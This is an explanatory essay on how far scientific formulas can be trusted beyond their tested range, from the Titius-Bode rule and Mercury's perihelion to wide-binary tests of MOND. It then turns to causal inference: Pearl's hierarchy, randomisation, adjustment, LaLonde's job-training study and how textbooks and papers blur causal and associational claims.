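The Titius-Bode rule, which the German astronomers Johann Titius and Johann Bode made known in the 1760s and 1770s, is a formula for the planets' distances from the Sun. It gives 0.4 AU for Mercury and 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ AU for each body farther out, with n = 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth and so on.

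| Body | Distance by the rule (AU) | Actual distance (AU) |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| Venus | 0.7 | 0.72 |
| Earth | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.6 | 1.52 |
| Ceres | 2.8 | 2.77 |
| Jupiter | 5.2 | 5.20 |
| Saturn | 10.0 | 9.6 |
| Uranus | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Neptune | 38.8 | 30.1 |

Nobody knew of Uranus or the dwarf planet Ceres when Titius stated the rule. Astronomers discovered them in 1781 and 1801, close to the distances it gives, so the rule had held for two new cases before it failed for Neptune in 1846. Astronomers had no accepted explanation of why the distances should nearly double, so they had no reason to expect the rule to fail at Neptune and no way to correct it afterwards. Applied to Neptune's actual distance, Kepler's formula gives the correct period of 165 years.

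### Mercury's 43 arcseconds

Newton's formula has limits too, and general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity from 1915, shows where they lie. They first appeared in the orbit of Mercury, an ellipse whose closest point to the Sun moves round by about 575 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Under Newton's formula, the pull of the other planets accounts for 532 of these, which leaves 43 unexplained.

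To see where the 43 come from, let r be Mercury's distance from the Sun, u = 1/r, φ the angle through which it has moved, h its angular momentum per kilogram and c the speed of light. General relativity gives

d²u/dφ² + u = GM/h² + 3GMu²/c².

Newton's theory gives the same equation without the last term. Without that term, the solution is an ellipse that closes on itself. With it, the planet reaches its closest point slightly later on every round, after an extra angle of

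6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)),

where e measures how elongated the ellipse is. For the Sun, GM/c² is 1.477 km. Mercury's average distance is 57.9 million km and e is 0.206, so a(1 − e²) is 55.5 million km. The extra angle comes to 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians, or 0.1035 arcseconds. Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, and 415 × 0.1035 is 43.

The same theory predicts the error elsewhere. For the Earth, the extra angle adds up to only 3.8 arcseconds a century. More generally, the ratio GM/(c²r) indicates how far one can trust Newton's formula. It is about 0.00000003 at Mercury's distance from the Sun and almost 0.2 at the surface of a typical neutron star, where the formula is badly wrong. Newton's formula does not contain c, so nobody could have worked out this limit from the formula alone.

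### A misfit has more than one remedy

By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from its calculated path by up to two arcminutes. The calculation relied on Newton's inverse-square formula for gravity and on a list of the bodies that pull on Uranus, and either could be wrong. George Airy, Britain's Astronomer Royal, thought the formula might fail so far from the Sun. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England kept the formula and calculated where an unknown planet would have to be. In September 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of Le Verrier's predicted position. Le Verrier and Adams had both used the Titius-Bode rule to guess the planet's distance and put it too far out, but the direction they calculated was nearly right.

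Le Verrier proposed the same kind of explanation for Mercury. In 1859 he reported an unexplained advance of the planet's perihelion, which he estimated at 38 arcseconds a century, and attributed it to matter inside Mercury's orbit. An amateur astronomer claimed to have seen a planet there, and Le Verrier named it Vulcan. Observers looked for Vulcan for decades, especially during eclipses, but never confirmed that it existed.

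Others changed the law of gravity. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall proposed that the force falls off with r to the power 2.00000016 instead of r². When the exponent exceeds 2 by a small amount δ, the closest point of a nearly circular orbit advances by πδ radians per orbit. For Hall's exponent this is 0.104 arcseconds, the amount needed to explain Mercury's motion. But the same advance applies to every orbit, and the Moon completes 1,337 orbits in a century, so the closest point of its orbit should move an extra 139 arcseconds in that time. Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's motion, published in 1903, agreed with observation far too closely to allow such a large extra advance.

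So the discrepancy in each planet's motion was real, but astronomers couldn't tell from it which assumption to give up. Astronomers face a similar choice today. Stars in the outer parts of galaxies move faster than the pull of the visible matter allows. Most astronomers infer unseen dark matter, as Le Verrier inferred Neptune. A minority follows the physicist Mordehai Milgrom, who in 1983 proposed changing the law instead, in a theory called Modified Newtonian Dynamics (MOND).

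### Testing the inverse-square law at its edges

The exponent 2 has an explanation of its own. Gravity's influence spreads out over the surface of a sphere, whose area grows with r². If space had one extra dimension, curled up to a tiny size, the influence would also spread into it at short distances, and the force would fall off with r³ there. Physicists look for such departures with modern versions of Cavendish's balance. They usually express the result by multiplying the gravitational energy of two masses by

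1 + αe^(−r/λ),

where α is the strength of an extra attraction compared with gravity and λ is its range. A group at the University of Washington reported in 2020 on a balance with patterned metal discs, which it used at separations from 3 mm down to 52 thousandths of a millimetre. The inverse-square law held. An extra attraction as strong as gravity itself (α = 1) could have a range of at most 39 thousandths of a millimetre. At shorter ranges, a much stronger one could still have escaped notice.

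Milgrom's proposal, MOND, concerns accelerations of around 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ m/s² and below, about 50 million times smaller than the Earth's acceleration towards the Sun. Wide binaries, pairs of stars thousands of AU apart, attract each other about this weakly. Dark matter can't explain an excess speed in them, because far too little of it would lie within their orbits. According to *Estimator forensics for the wide-binary gravity test* (2026), MOND makes the attraction 35 to 40% stronger and the relative speeds about 18% higher. Two stars with a combined mass of 1.4 solar masses, orbiting each other 10,000 AU apart, would have a relative speed of 417 m/s under MOND instead of 352 m/s. A third star too faint to see can increase the relative speed by as much.

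The European space telescope Gaia has measured the positions and sideways motions of many thousands of such pairs, and astronomers have drawn opposite conclusions from the data. Indranil Banik and colleagues found in 2024 that the data favoured Newton's law of gravity by 19 standard errors. Groups led by Kyu-Hyun Chae and Xavier Hernandez reported an anomaly of up to about five standard errors.

Much of the disagreement is about which pairs to leave out. Banik's group divided each pair's speed by the speed Newton's formula gives for a circular orbit, and in practice discarded nearly every pair for which the uncertainty in this ratio exceeded 0.1. Chae and Yoon (2026) argue in *Revisiting Data Quality Control and Multiple-star Modeling in Wide Binary Gravity Tests* that this filter is biased. An error of 35 m/s is 7% of the expected speed at 5,000 AU but 10% at 10,000 AU, so the filter removes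 more of the widest pairs, where an anomaly should appear. In their simulation of pairs that obey Newton's formula, the filter lowers the typical ratio at large separations when errors are 35 m/s, which they consider typical, but not when errors are 20 m/s.

Critics make similar complaints about the studies that found an anomaly. In *A Quality Framework for Testing Gravity with Wide Binaries*, Cookson and colleagues (2026) fault Hernandez for comparing the data with both theories without allowing for contamination. Chae and Yoon reply that Cookson's sample has only 61 pairs at low accelerations, and that a sample with eight times as many shows the anomaly. Chae and Yoon also reject a study by Valeri Makarov, who found no sign of MOND in 103,169 pairs. They say the study ignores hidden companions and the pull of the Milky Way, which in MOND alters the motion within each pair.

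Spectra add the speed along the line of sight, which lets astronomers reconstruct orbits in three dimensions. In January 2026, Chae's group did this for 36 pairs in *Detection of Gravitational Anomaly at Low Acceleration* and found gravity 1.6 times as strong as Newton's formula gives. Two pairs dominate the result because their members move too fast for Newtonian gravity to hold them together.

Saad and Ting (2026), in *No Gravitational Anomaly in Wide Binaries from Forward Modeling of 3D Orbits*, reanalysed the same pairs and found a strength of 1.00, with an uncertainty of about 0.2. They treated the size of each orbit as a separate unknown, whereas Chae's method calculates it from the separation on the sky. When they switched to a similar calculation, they got 1.56. Chae, Park and Yoon (2026), in *On the Proper 3D Modeling of Orbits in Wide Binary Gravity Tests*, also treated the size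 as unknown but still found a strength of about 1.7. They attribute Saad and Ting's Newtonian result to an error in the code or to inflated measurement errors.

A third group supports Newton. Pasquini, Saglia and colleagues (2026), in *Orbital Parameters for 64 Wide Binary Systems*, found Newtonian orbits for 64 of 69 pairs, with speeds between 0.93 and 1.03 times what the formula predicts. One of the five exceptions, HD 189739 and HD 189760, is also one of the two pairs that dominate the result of Chae's group. Pasquini's group thinks these two stars are probably no longer gravitationally bound to each other, while Chae's group treats them as an intact binary under stronger gravity than Newton's.

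As with Vulcan, a mismatch could mean that something has been overlooked or that the law is wrong. Astronomers who drop every pair that would be unbound under Newton's formula also drop the best evidence against it. But if they keep them all, stars that are merely drifting apart will look like stronger gravity. Pasquini's group got its narrow range from pairs that already have a Newtonian orbit, which makes an excess less likely to show up. Saad and Ting made a similar selection in *High-Precision Differential Radial Velocities of C3PO Wide Binaries* (2026), keeping 57 of 85 pairs. These disagree with MOND by 2.5 or 1.5 standard errors, depending on how the theory passes from strong to weak accelerations, and none lies deep in the range where MOND differs most from Newton's formula.

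Several independent groups find no anomaly, and the three-dimensional case for one depends heavily on two pairs of stars, so the evidence so far favours Newton's law but does not exclude a modest departure from it. Gaia's fourth catalogue, released on 2 December 2026, may settle the matter. According to CNRS's *Gaia DR4* (2026), it covers 66 months of observations, almost twice as many as the third. *Estimator forensics for the wide-binary gravity test* proposes a protocol fixed before the release, so that nobody can choose the filters after seeing their effect.

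### Do explanations give formulas their reach?

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that formulas get their reach, the ability to solve problems beyond those they were made for, from the explanations behind them. He calls an explanation good if it is hard to vary while still accounting for the facts. The ancient Greeks explained winter by the grief of the goddess Demeter, whose daughter had to spend part of each year in the underworld. A different god with a different grievance would have explained winter just as well. The explanation based on the tilt of the Earth's axis does not allow such substitutions. Someone with no reports from Australia can infer from it that Australia has winter in July, without assuming that Australia resembles Greece.

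Io fits this account. Newton's explanation showed that the constant in Kepler's third law depends on the mass of the central body, so applying the law to Io means replacing the Sun's mass with Jupiter's. The Titius-Bode rule fits less well, because it held for Uranus and Ceres even though it had no explanation. A formula without an explanation may keep working, but nobody can tell how long it will do so.

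Russell had raised a difficulty for any such view. For every formula that fits the facts so far, infinitely many others fit them equally well and diverge later. One such formula is Newton's with a G that doubles on 1 January 2030. Russell wrote that scientists choose the simplest formula, but that this is a rule of method and not a law of nature. If that formula fails, they adopt the simplest one that remains, and don't feel that any principle has been refuted. He thought excluding formulas that mention the date would help, but didn't know whether this was enough. It is not, because some of the other formulas don't mention the date, such as those with Hall's exponent of 2.00000016 or an extra attraction with a range of a hundredth of a millimetre.

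Deutsch would reject the doubling G without waiting for 2030, because it spoils a good explanation without explaining why G would double or why it would happen in 2030. His own example is a theory that eating a kilogram of grass cures the common cold. It is easy to test, but nobody bothers, because it doesn't explain how grass would do this. Hall's exponent is also unexplained, while the exponent 2 follows from the geometry of space. This is a good reason to prefer Newton's formula to its rivals, but it doesn't prove them false. Russell is still right that nature could contain a change that nobody can explain.

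Instrumentalists, who regard theories as tools for prediction, draw the more cautious conclusion that we should trust a formula only in the range where it has passed tests. This policy would have prevented the mistakes about Io and Neptune. Russell described a similar practice in the making of the *Nautical Almanac* for 1915, which lists the positions of the Sun, Moon and planets. Its makers had to assume only that gravitation would stay the same until the end of that year.

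Without some explanation of why a formula holds, nobody can say which differences take a case outside its tested range. A planet 1 AU from a star is well inside the distances for which astronomers have checked T² = a³, but if the star has twice the Sun's mass, the planet's year lasts 258 days, not 365. The star may also differ from the Sun in colour, age and position in the sky, none of which matters in itself. An instrumentalist can reply that further tests will reveal which differences matter, as later measurements revealed that falling bodies accelerate differently at different latitudes, which Galileo could not have noticed. Further tests work for falling bodies, but engineers who deflect an asteroid with a spacecraft may have only one attempt.

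Formulas that remain correct after their explanations are rejected are a harder problem for Deutsch. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked how much work a steam engine can get from heat. Like many scientists of his time, he believed that heat is an indestructible fluid called caloric, which drives an engine by flowing from hot to cold as water drives a mill by falling. If some engine got more work from a given flow of caloric than a perfectly reversible engine, it could run the reversible engine backwards, return all the caloric to the boiler and still have work left over. That would be perpetual motion, which Carnot ruled out. He concluded that no engine can get more work from the same flow of caloric than a reversible one, and that the limit depends only on the temperatures between which the engine runs.

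The limit on heat engines still holds, although caloric doesn't exist. In modern terms, the largest share of heat that an engine can turn into work is 1 − T₂/T₁, where T₁ and T₂ are the temperatures of the hot and cold sides in kelvin. Similarly, in 1823 the French physicist Augustin Fresnel derived the share of light that glass reflects by assuming that light is a vibration in an elastic ether. Physicists later gave up the ether but kept his formulas, which give 4% for light that strikes ordinary glass head-on.

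Deutsch could answer that each formula got its reach from the part of the explanation that was true. Rudolf Clausius rebuilt Carnot's argument in 1850 without caloric. In his version, the two coupled engines would move heat from the cold side to the hot side without outside work, which never happens. So the argument depended on comparing two engines and didn't need the fluid. But nobody could have known this in 1824. For an engine that takes in 1,000 joules at 500 kelvin and has a cold side at 300 kelvin, Carnot's limit allows 400 joules of work, and the other 600 go to the cold side. According to the caloric theory, all 1,000 arrive there. An engineer of the time would have had the same explanation for both conclusions, but only the limit on work was right.

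## What observation and experiment can settle

Some causal questions stay open no matter how many observations anyone collects. Two small models of coins, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, show why.

- In the copying model, X is a fair coin. Y copies X with probability 0.9 and otherwise shows the opposite side.
- In the hidden-coin model, a fair coin H that nobody sees fixes X, so X always equals H. Y copies H with probability 0.9.

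Both models produce the same records:

| | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 45% | 5% |
| X = 0 | 5% | 45% |

In both models, therefore, P(Y=1|X=1) is 0.45/0.50 = 0.9. But if someone turns X to heads by hand, the models give different results. In the copying model, Y also comes up heads with probability 0.9. In the hidden-coin model, Y still copies H, which shows heads half the time, so P(Y=1|do(X=1)) is 0.5. A short experiment could distinguish the models. If someone sets X to 1 a hundred times, Y should equal 1 about 90 times in the copying model and about 50 in the hidden-coin model.

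### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, prove that this problem is general. Following Pearl, they sort questions into three layers:

- Association: how likely is y among the cases in which X happens to be x?
- Intervention: how likely is y if someone sets X to x?
- Counterfactuals: given what did happen, what would have happened if X had been different? An example is whether a patient who took a drug and died would have lived without it.

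For a given structural model, a higher layer collapses to a lower one if every model that agrees with the given model on the lower layer also agrees with it on the higher layer. Lower-layer data would then be enough to answer the higher layer's questions. The theorem covers all structural models without loops over a given set of variables, and treats models as the same if they agree on every counterfactual question. According to the theorem, the models for which any layer collapses form a set of Lebesgue measure zero.

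Lebesgue measure generalises length, area and volume. A line drawn across a square has infinitely many points but no area, so a point thrown at random into the square has probability 0 of landing exactly on it. Similarly, a structural model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability 0 of having a collapse. This is the sense in which the layers "almost always" differ. Exceptions exist, and real mechanisms aren't drawn at random. If Y always copied X, for example, experiments would show that Y always takes the value someone gives X. That would also settle what Y would have been on any particular toss if X had landed the other way.

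The word "almost" matters only for counterfactuals. Intervention never collapses to association, since every model has a rival that fits the same observations and gives a different answer about some intervention. If the variables are associated, the rival can make them all depend on one hidden cause, like the hidden coin. If they are not associated, the rival can contain an effect that leaves no trace in the records. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example that amounts to four equally common types of patient:

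| Takes the drug | Recovers | Would recover with the drug | Would recover without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | no |
| no | no | yes | no |
| no | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | yes |

The drug would help only patients who don't currently take it, and if everyone took it, three quarters would recover. It looks useless because half of those who take it recover, and so do half of those who don't.

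Causal inference from observations is still possible under the theorem, but it requires causal assumptions as well as data. Nancy Cartwright's phrase "no causes in, no causes out" sums up this requirement.

### Randomisation and adjustment

The associational and causal readings agree when whatever determines X is unrelated to the other causes of Y. Randomisation achieves this because the experimenter replaces the usual mechanism for X with a coin toss or a random number. Within the experiment, P(y|X = x) then equals P(y|do(x)), and comparing the average of Y across values of X estimates the effect of X on Y.

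Without randomisation, even the sign of an estimated effect can be wrong. In another invented example from Bareinboim and colleagues, doctors decide who gets a drug, and the survival rate is 43 percentage points higher among patients who get it than among those who don't. But 40% of all patients would survive if nobody got the drug, and only 25% if everybody did. The doctors gave the drug mainly to the patients it helped. Cavendish managed without random assignment because he could move his weights back and forth and watch the arm follow, but a doctor can't withdraw a drug and return the patient to the starting point.

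When nobody can randomise, researchers often adjust for recorded variables instead. If a set of variables Z accounts for all the confounding, then

P(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|x, z) P(z).

The formula weights each value of z by how common it is in the whole population, as with motivation in the job-training example. For the barometer, Z is the air pressure, which is low on 20% of days. With the needle low, a storm follows on 60% of low-pressure days and 5% of high-pressure days, so the formula gives 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.16. Dividing by the barometer's error rates gave the same 16% earlier.

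The formula depends on three assumptions:

- Setting X leaves Z unchanged, so each value of z stays as common as before. This fails if Z is an effect of X.
- Among cases with the same z, those that happen to have X = x don't differ from the rest in anything else that affects Y. This is unconfoundedness, and it allows P(y|x, z) to stand in for P(y|do(x), z).
- Some cases with X = x occur at every value of z. This is overlap, and without it P(y|x, z) has no data behind it.

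The hidden-coin model shows why overlap matters. X always equals H, so even if someone recorded H, they would find no cases with X = 1 and H = 0. The formula requires the probability of Y = 1 in those cases.

Identification means deriving, from stated assumptions, a formula that expresses a causal effect in terms of probabilities that can be estimated from data. The formula gives the correct effect if the assumptions are true, but deriving it does not test whether they are true.

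Adjusting for an extra variable can bias an estimate of X's effect on Y. Pearl's back-door criterion uses a causal diagram to identify a set of variables that is sufficient for adjustment. The set must contain no effect of X and block every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X. A common effect of two variables already blocks the path through it, and adjusting for it opens that path. Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, illustrate this with a mechanic who sees only cars that won't start. Flat batteries and broken starter motors may be unrelated among cars in general, but if a car that won't start has a good battery, its starter motor is probably broken.

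### Job training, with and without a control group

Researchers can check adjustment against a randomised trial by replacing the trial's control group with people from outside the trial and trying to recover the trial's result. The economist Robert LaLonde did this in 1986 with the National Supported Work programme, which gave up to 12 months of training to Americans with very poor job prospects. Imbens and Xu (2024) describe the study and reanalyse its data in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*.

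LaLonde used a trial with 297 trained men and 425 randomly chosen controls, in which training raised yearly earnings by about $886. For women, with 600 trained and 585 controls, the gain was about $851. He then replaced the controls with people from two national surveys, one with about 16,000 men and the other with 2,490. The usual regressions now produced widely varying estimates, many of them large and negative. Their standard errors were modest, so a reader couldn't tell from them that the estimates were wrong, and tests of fit didn't identify the better ones.

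Few men in the surveys resembled those in the trial. The men in the trial had earned about $3,000 in 1975, while those in the two surveys had earned $14,000 and $19,000 on average. A linear regression can still produce an estimate by extending its line from one group to the other, but that estimate depends on the line being right where there are few data.

In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached a more hopeful conclusion, with estimates close to the trial's. They kept the 185 trained men and 260 controls whose 1974 earnings were also known, and the trial effect for this group was $1,794. For each man they estimated a propensity score, the probability of being in the programme given his recorded characteristics, and compared trained men with survey men who had similar scores.

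Imbens and Xu applied a range of modern methods to the same men. They also trimmed the samples, dropping people without a close counterpart, and recalculated the trial's result for those who remained:

| Survey used for comparison | Trial's result | Difference without adjustment | Estimates after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Population Survey, all | $1,794 | −$8,497 | All positive, several close to the trial |
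| The same, trimmed | $1,911 | $1,483 | Grouped around the trial's result |
| Panel Study of Income Dynamics, all | $1,794 | −$15,204 | From $4 to $2,420 |
| The same, trimmed | $306 | −$1,505 | All negative |

Adjustment removed most of a very large bias, and trimming made the methods agree with each other. But methods that agree can still differ from the trial, as they did in the trimmed Panel Study data, although the standard errors there are too large for the difference to be statistically significant.

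The trial's estimate is also imprecise. *Looking Forward to Constructing Better Causal Comparisons* (2026), which still uses these data as a benchmark, gives the $1,794 estimate a standard error of $670. *A Python Library For Empirical Calibration* (2019) reports a 95% confidence interval from $479 to $3,110, so quite different estimates can all count as agreeing with the trial.

The success with Dehejia and Wahba's men hasn't carried over well. For LaLonde's original men, most modern estimates are negative, as his own often were. Many of the estimates for women are close to the trial's, but their standard errors are large. Even where the estimated average effect is right, the estimates for particular kinds of men are not. Those effects range from −$236 to $3,817 in the trial, while estimates using the Current Population Survey range from −$5,667 to $7,102 before trimming. Imbens and Xu conclude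 that the widely used combination of Dehejia and Wahba's sample with this survey looks like an outlier.

### Advertising, with billions of records

Small samples or comparisons between people from different surveys could explain LaLonde's results, but not those of Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022). *Close Enough?* studied 663 randomised advertising experiments on Facebook, with 7.9 billion records, one for each user in each experiment. It set aside the control groups and compared users who had seen an ad with users who were eligible to see it but had not. The platform had measured the behaviour of both in the same way.

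To make the two groups comparable, they adjusted for more than 5,000 characteristics, including past purchases and Facebook's own predictions of how each user would respond. They used two methods. One compares users with similar propensity scores. The other, double machine learning, combines a model of who sees the ad with a model of who responds, so that small errors in either do little harm. The table gives the median lift, which is the percentage by which the ad increased a response among those who saw it:

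| Response | Randomised trials | Double machine learning | Propensity scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For a typical experiment, the lift estimated by double machine learning differed from the trial's by 115 percentage points for early steps, 103 for middle steps and 57 for final steps. The difference was statistically significant in 75% of the 1,673 comparisons. An advertiser relying on these estimates would often have paid for sales that would have happened anyway. Still, both double machine learning and the other adjustment method came closer to the trial's result than the unadjusted comparison did about four times in five.

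Gordon and his co-authors attribute the errors more to the data than to the methods. Each time Facebook has space for an ad, it runs an auction that favours users who are likely to respond. The auction uses information from that moment that platforms typically don't store, so no later analysis can adjust for it. This makes advertising an especially hard case, and the errors may not be the same size in medicine or education. Both methods did better for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser.

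### Inferring direction from noise

LaLonde and Gordon knew which variable could affect which. When the direction is unknown and nobody can experiment, researchers can sometimes infer it from the shape of the noise. Suppose X is the roll of a die, and a coin flip determines whether Y is X or X + 1. The scatter of Y around its average is then the same for every X. The scatter of X, however, depends on Y, because X may be 3 or 4 if Y is 4, but only one value of X is possible if Y is 1 or 7. The data therefore don't fit a model in which Y affects X and independent noise is added.

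An additive noise model has the form Y = f(X) + E, where f can be any curve and the noise E is independent of X. Mooij and colleagues describe how to look for the direction:

1. Fit a curve that predicts Y from X, and record the errors.
2. Fit a curve that predicts X from Y, and record the errors.
3. Measure how strongly the errors depend on the predictor in each case.
4. Choose the direction with the weaker dependence.

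They prove that, with enough data, one version of this procedure finds the right causal direction if an additive noise model fits in only one direction. The main exception is a linear relationship between normally distributed variables, where such a model fits in both directions. The job-training example was of this kind, so we couldn't tell from records of attendance and income whether attendance affected income or the reverse. The procedure also assumes that X and Y have no common cause, that there is no feedback between them, and that nobody selected the cases based on a common effect of X and Y.

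To test methods for telling cause from effect on real data, Mooij and colleagues collected 100 pairs of variables with a known causal direction, such as the altitude and temperature of weather stations. These are known as the Tübingen cause-effect pairs. One of the best methods, based on additive noise, was right for 63% of them, with an uncertainty of 10 percentage points, compared with 50% for guessing.

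Later methods have done better, though it is hard to tell by how much. *Cause-Effect Inference in Location-Scale Noise Models* (2023) allows the size of the noise to vary with the cause and reports 82% on 99 pairs, giving less weight to pairs from the same source. In *FoundCause*, Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) trained a neural network on artificial causal models. On cause-effect pairs, it was more accurate than the other methods of this kind that they tested. The method in *Graph Dirichlet Energy for Fitting-Free Bivariate Causal Inference* (October 2026) reached 68%, whether or not pairs from the same source were given less weight.

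Researchers can't rank the methods by these figures. With 100 pairs, chance alone can move a score of 70% by about nine points in either direction, and the studies follow different rules. In the working paper *One Ruler*, Stienstra (2026) re-ran or checked several methods and required an answer for every pair. SLOPE scored 77.2%, below its published 82.4%, because the published figure left out pairs on which it gave no answer. Stienstra also tried a method that sorts each variable by the other, runs an ordinary file compressor on the results, and chooses the direction that compresses better. It scored 74.7%, and 88% on the half of the pairs where the difference was clearest.

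Some of this success may come from the collection of pairs. *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* (2026) notes that causes in the Tübingen pairs are more often discrete than effects, so a method could score well by picking the variable with fewer distinct values. The pairs also leave out the problem that epidemiologists and economists usually face. They often know which variable could be the cause, but need to find out whether it has any effect or whether a confounder explains the association. Mooij and colleagues don't claim that their methods can do this. In a simulation of 500 pairs linked only by a hidden common cause, Stienstra's compressor still output a causal direction, although neither variable in a pair caused the other.

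### Which assumptions anyone can test

| Method | Assumption | Can anyone test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Chance alone decides who gets the treatment | The experimenter arranges this, and can check that the groups start out alike |
| Randomised trial | Assignment affects the outcome only through the treatment | Partly, for example by giving the controls a dummy pill |
| Adjustment | Overlap | Yes, by comparing propensity scores |
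| Adjustment | Unconfoundedness | Only indirectly |
| Direction from noise | The noise enters in the assumed way | Yes, because the data may fit neither direction |
| Direction from noise | No common cause, feedback or selection | Not in general, from two variables alone |

A placebo test checks unconfoundedness indirectly by estimating the treatment's "effect" on something it cannot have affected. Imbens and Xu used earnings in 1975, before the training began. With the trial's own controls, the estimates were close to zero. With the survey groups, every method gave a large negative effect, even after trimming. This casts doubt on the best-known success of adjustment, because without the trial, a careful researcher would have had good reason to reject the estimates that were close to the trial's $1,794.

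Imbens and Xu also reanalysed a survey of Massachusetts lottery players used to study how the size of a prize affected later earnings. The survey recorded six years of earnings before the win, so they could adjust for some years and use others as placebos. Here the placebo tests supported unconfoundedness, though they could still have missed a confounder that affected earnings only after the win.

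Assumptions about noise are easier to check. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests for Linear Non-Gaussian Structural Equation Models* (2023) sorts 99 of the Tübingen pairs into those that fit a linear model without a hidden common cause, those that fit one with a hidden common cause, and those that probably need a nonlinear model. But a good fit doesn't prove the direction of causation. Mooij and colleagues acknowledge that the data could fit an additive noise model from X to Y even if Y causes X. They consider this unlikely because it would require a special match between the distribution of Y and the mechanism that turns Y into X.

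Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, prove that statistical data cannot verify any assumption that would let experiments settle counterfactual questions in general, even when the order of the variables in time is known. Data can verify a hypothesis only if the hypothesis remains true under every sufficiently small change to the model, and no such assumption does.

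Data can still refute an assumption that they cannot verify. In the town with the job training, one assumption might be that an hour of training raises everyone's income by the same amount. An experiment could refute this by showing that incomes vary more among trained people than among untrained people. An equal spread would not confirm it, because nobody can observe the same person's income both with and without the training.

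## How authors and readers confuse the two readings

Data can't verify the assumptions behind a causal claim, so readers depend on authors to say when a claim is causal. Textbooks and research papers often leave this unclear, and many readers then assume the claim is causal.

### Six econometrics textbooks

Chen and Pearl (2013), in *Regression and Causation*, checked six popular econometrics textbooks, in editions from 2000 to 2012, against 11 criteria. They wanted to know whether students learn to separate a structural equation, which gives E(Y|do(X)), from a regression, which gives E(Y|X). These were some of the results:

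| What the authors do | Textbooks |
|---|---|
| Set problems that need causal reasoning | Greene; Hill, Griffiths and Lim; Stock and Watson; Wooldridge |
| Say that each equation is meant to be causal | Stock and Watson; Wooldridge |
| Define the coefficient β by βX = E(Y\|X) | Hill, Griffiths and Lim; Kennedy; Stock and Watson |
| Explain that causal and predictive questions need different assumptions | Stock and Watson |
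| Use separate notation for E(Y\|X) and E(Y\|do(X)) | None |

All six call the structural equation a "regression".

Hill, Griffiths and Lim open with a city council that wants to know how much violent crime an extra million dollars for police would prevent. But they define the model's slope as the rate at which E(y|x) changes with x, which isn't the effect the council wants to know if cities with more crime hire more police. They then illustrate one of the model's assumptions with an intervention, in which a McDonald's owner sets the price of a Big Mac each week and counts the sales. Later they define the error as y − E(y|x) and require x to be uncorrelated with it, although their definition already guarantees this.

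William Greene's book has an equation for earnings in which δ is the coefficient for having gone to college. Greene says δ does not measure the value of a college education if the people who go would have earned more anyway. Chen and Pearl say it still does, because a structural coefficient keeps its meaning even when its least-squares estimate is biased.

Peter Kennedy advises economists to say "Granger-cause" instead of "cause". One series Granger-causes another if it helps predict the other, so a barometer reading could Granger-cause a storm. Yet Kennedy also says that economists can use their models to simulate policy changes.

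The survey is small, and Pearl is not a neutral judge of notation, because he introduced the symbol that all six books lack. Wooldridge separates the two readings fairly consistently using only words. In an essay on why economists have been slow to adopt causal diagrams, Imbens (2019) notes that another well-known textbook, *Mostly Harmless Econometrics*, has none and relies largely on potential outcomes. But the contradictions within single books are errors in any notation. Kennedy admitted that in an earlier edition he had carelessly equated βX with E(Y|X) without the necessary condition, and James Stock acknowledged a similar oversight.

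Economists outside Pearl's circle have made related complaints. Angrist and Pischke (2017) wrote that causal questions had risen to the top of economists' research agenda but still took "a back seat in the classroom". In *Causality in econometric pedagogy, 1953–2017*, Auld (2017) examined 32 textbooks and tried to explain why they contain so little causal language.

### Which side of the equals sign

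Readers also take cues from how an equation is arranged. The psychologists Daniel Mochon and Steven Sloman studied this in 2004 with different arrangements of the same equations. People could pick out the causal version, and their choice predicted which version they found easiest to understand and how they expected a change in one variable to affect the others. When they wrote equations themselves, they strongly preferred the version that matched their causal beliefs, with the causes on one side and the effect on the other.

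This habit works well for a = F/m applied to a trolley. It can mislead a reader who doesn't know the system, because authors also put a variable alone on the left for other reasons. In "rain = 1.1 + 8.9 N", rain is on the left only because someone wanted to predict it.

*Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* (2023) gives an example from nutrition:

energy stored = energy in − energy out.

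The energy balance equation is true because energy is conserved but, like the warehouse's stock equation, it is not a causal model. A person who eats 500 kilocalories less each day may also burn less, so the energy stored may fall by less than 500 kilocalories a day.

### What "associated with" conveys

Many medical researchers try to avoid causal language when they describe their results. Haber, Wieten and colleagues (2022), in *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research*, examined 1,170 articles published between 2010 and 2019, 65 from each of 18 leading health journals. None was a randomised trial, and each concerned one main exposure and one main outcome. Two reviewers independently rated how strongly the main sentence linking exposure and outcome implied a causal relationship, and how far any recommendation for action depended on such a relationship. A third reviewer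 saw both sets of ratings and made the final decision.

| Causal implication | Linking sentences in 1,170 abstracts | Recommendations in the 400 abstracts that had one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 5.3% |
| Weak | 34.2% | 19.0% |
| Moderate | 33.2% | 42.8% |
| Strong | 18.7% | 33.0% |

The main linking word was a form of "associate" in 46% of the abstracts and a form of "cause" in fewer than 1%. In abstracts that made a recommendation, the recommendation implied causation more strongly than the linking sentence in 44.5% of cases and less strongly in 15.3%. Some recommendations need no causal claim. For example, doctors can offer earlier check-ups to people with a warning sign of a disease even if the sign does not cause the disease. But telling people to change their diet makes sense only if diet affects the outcome.

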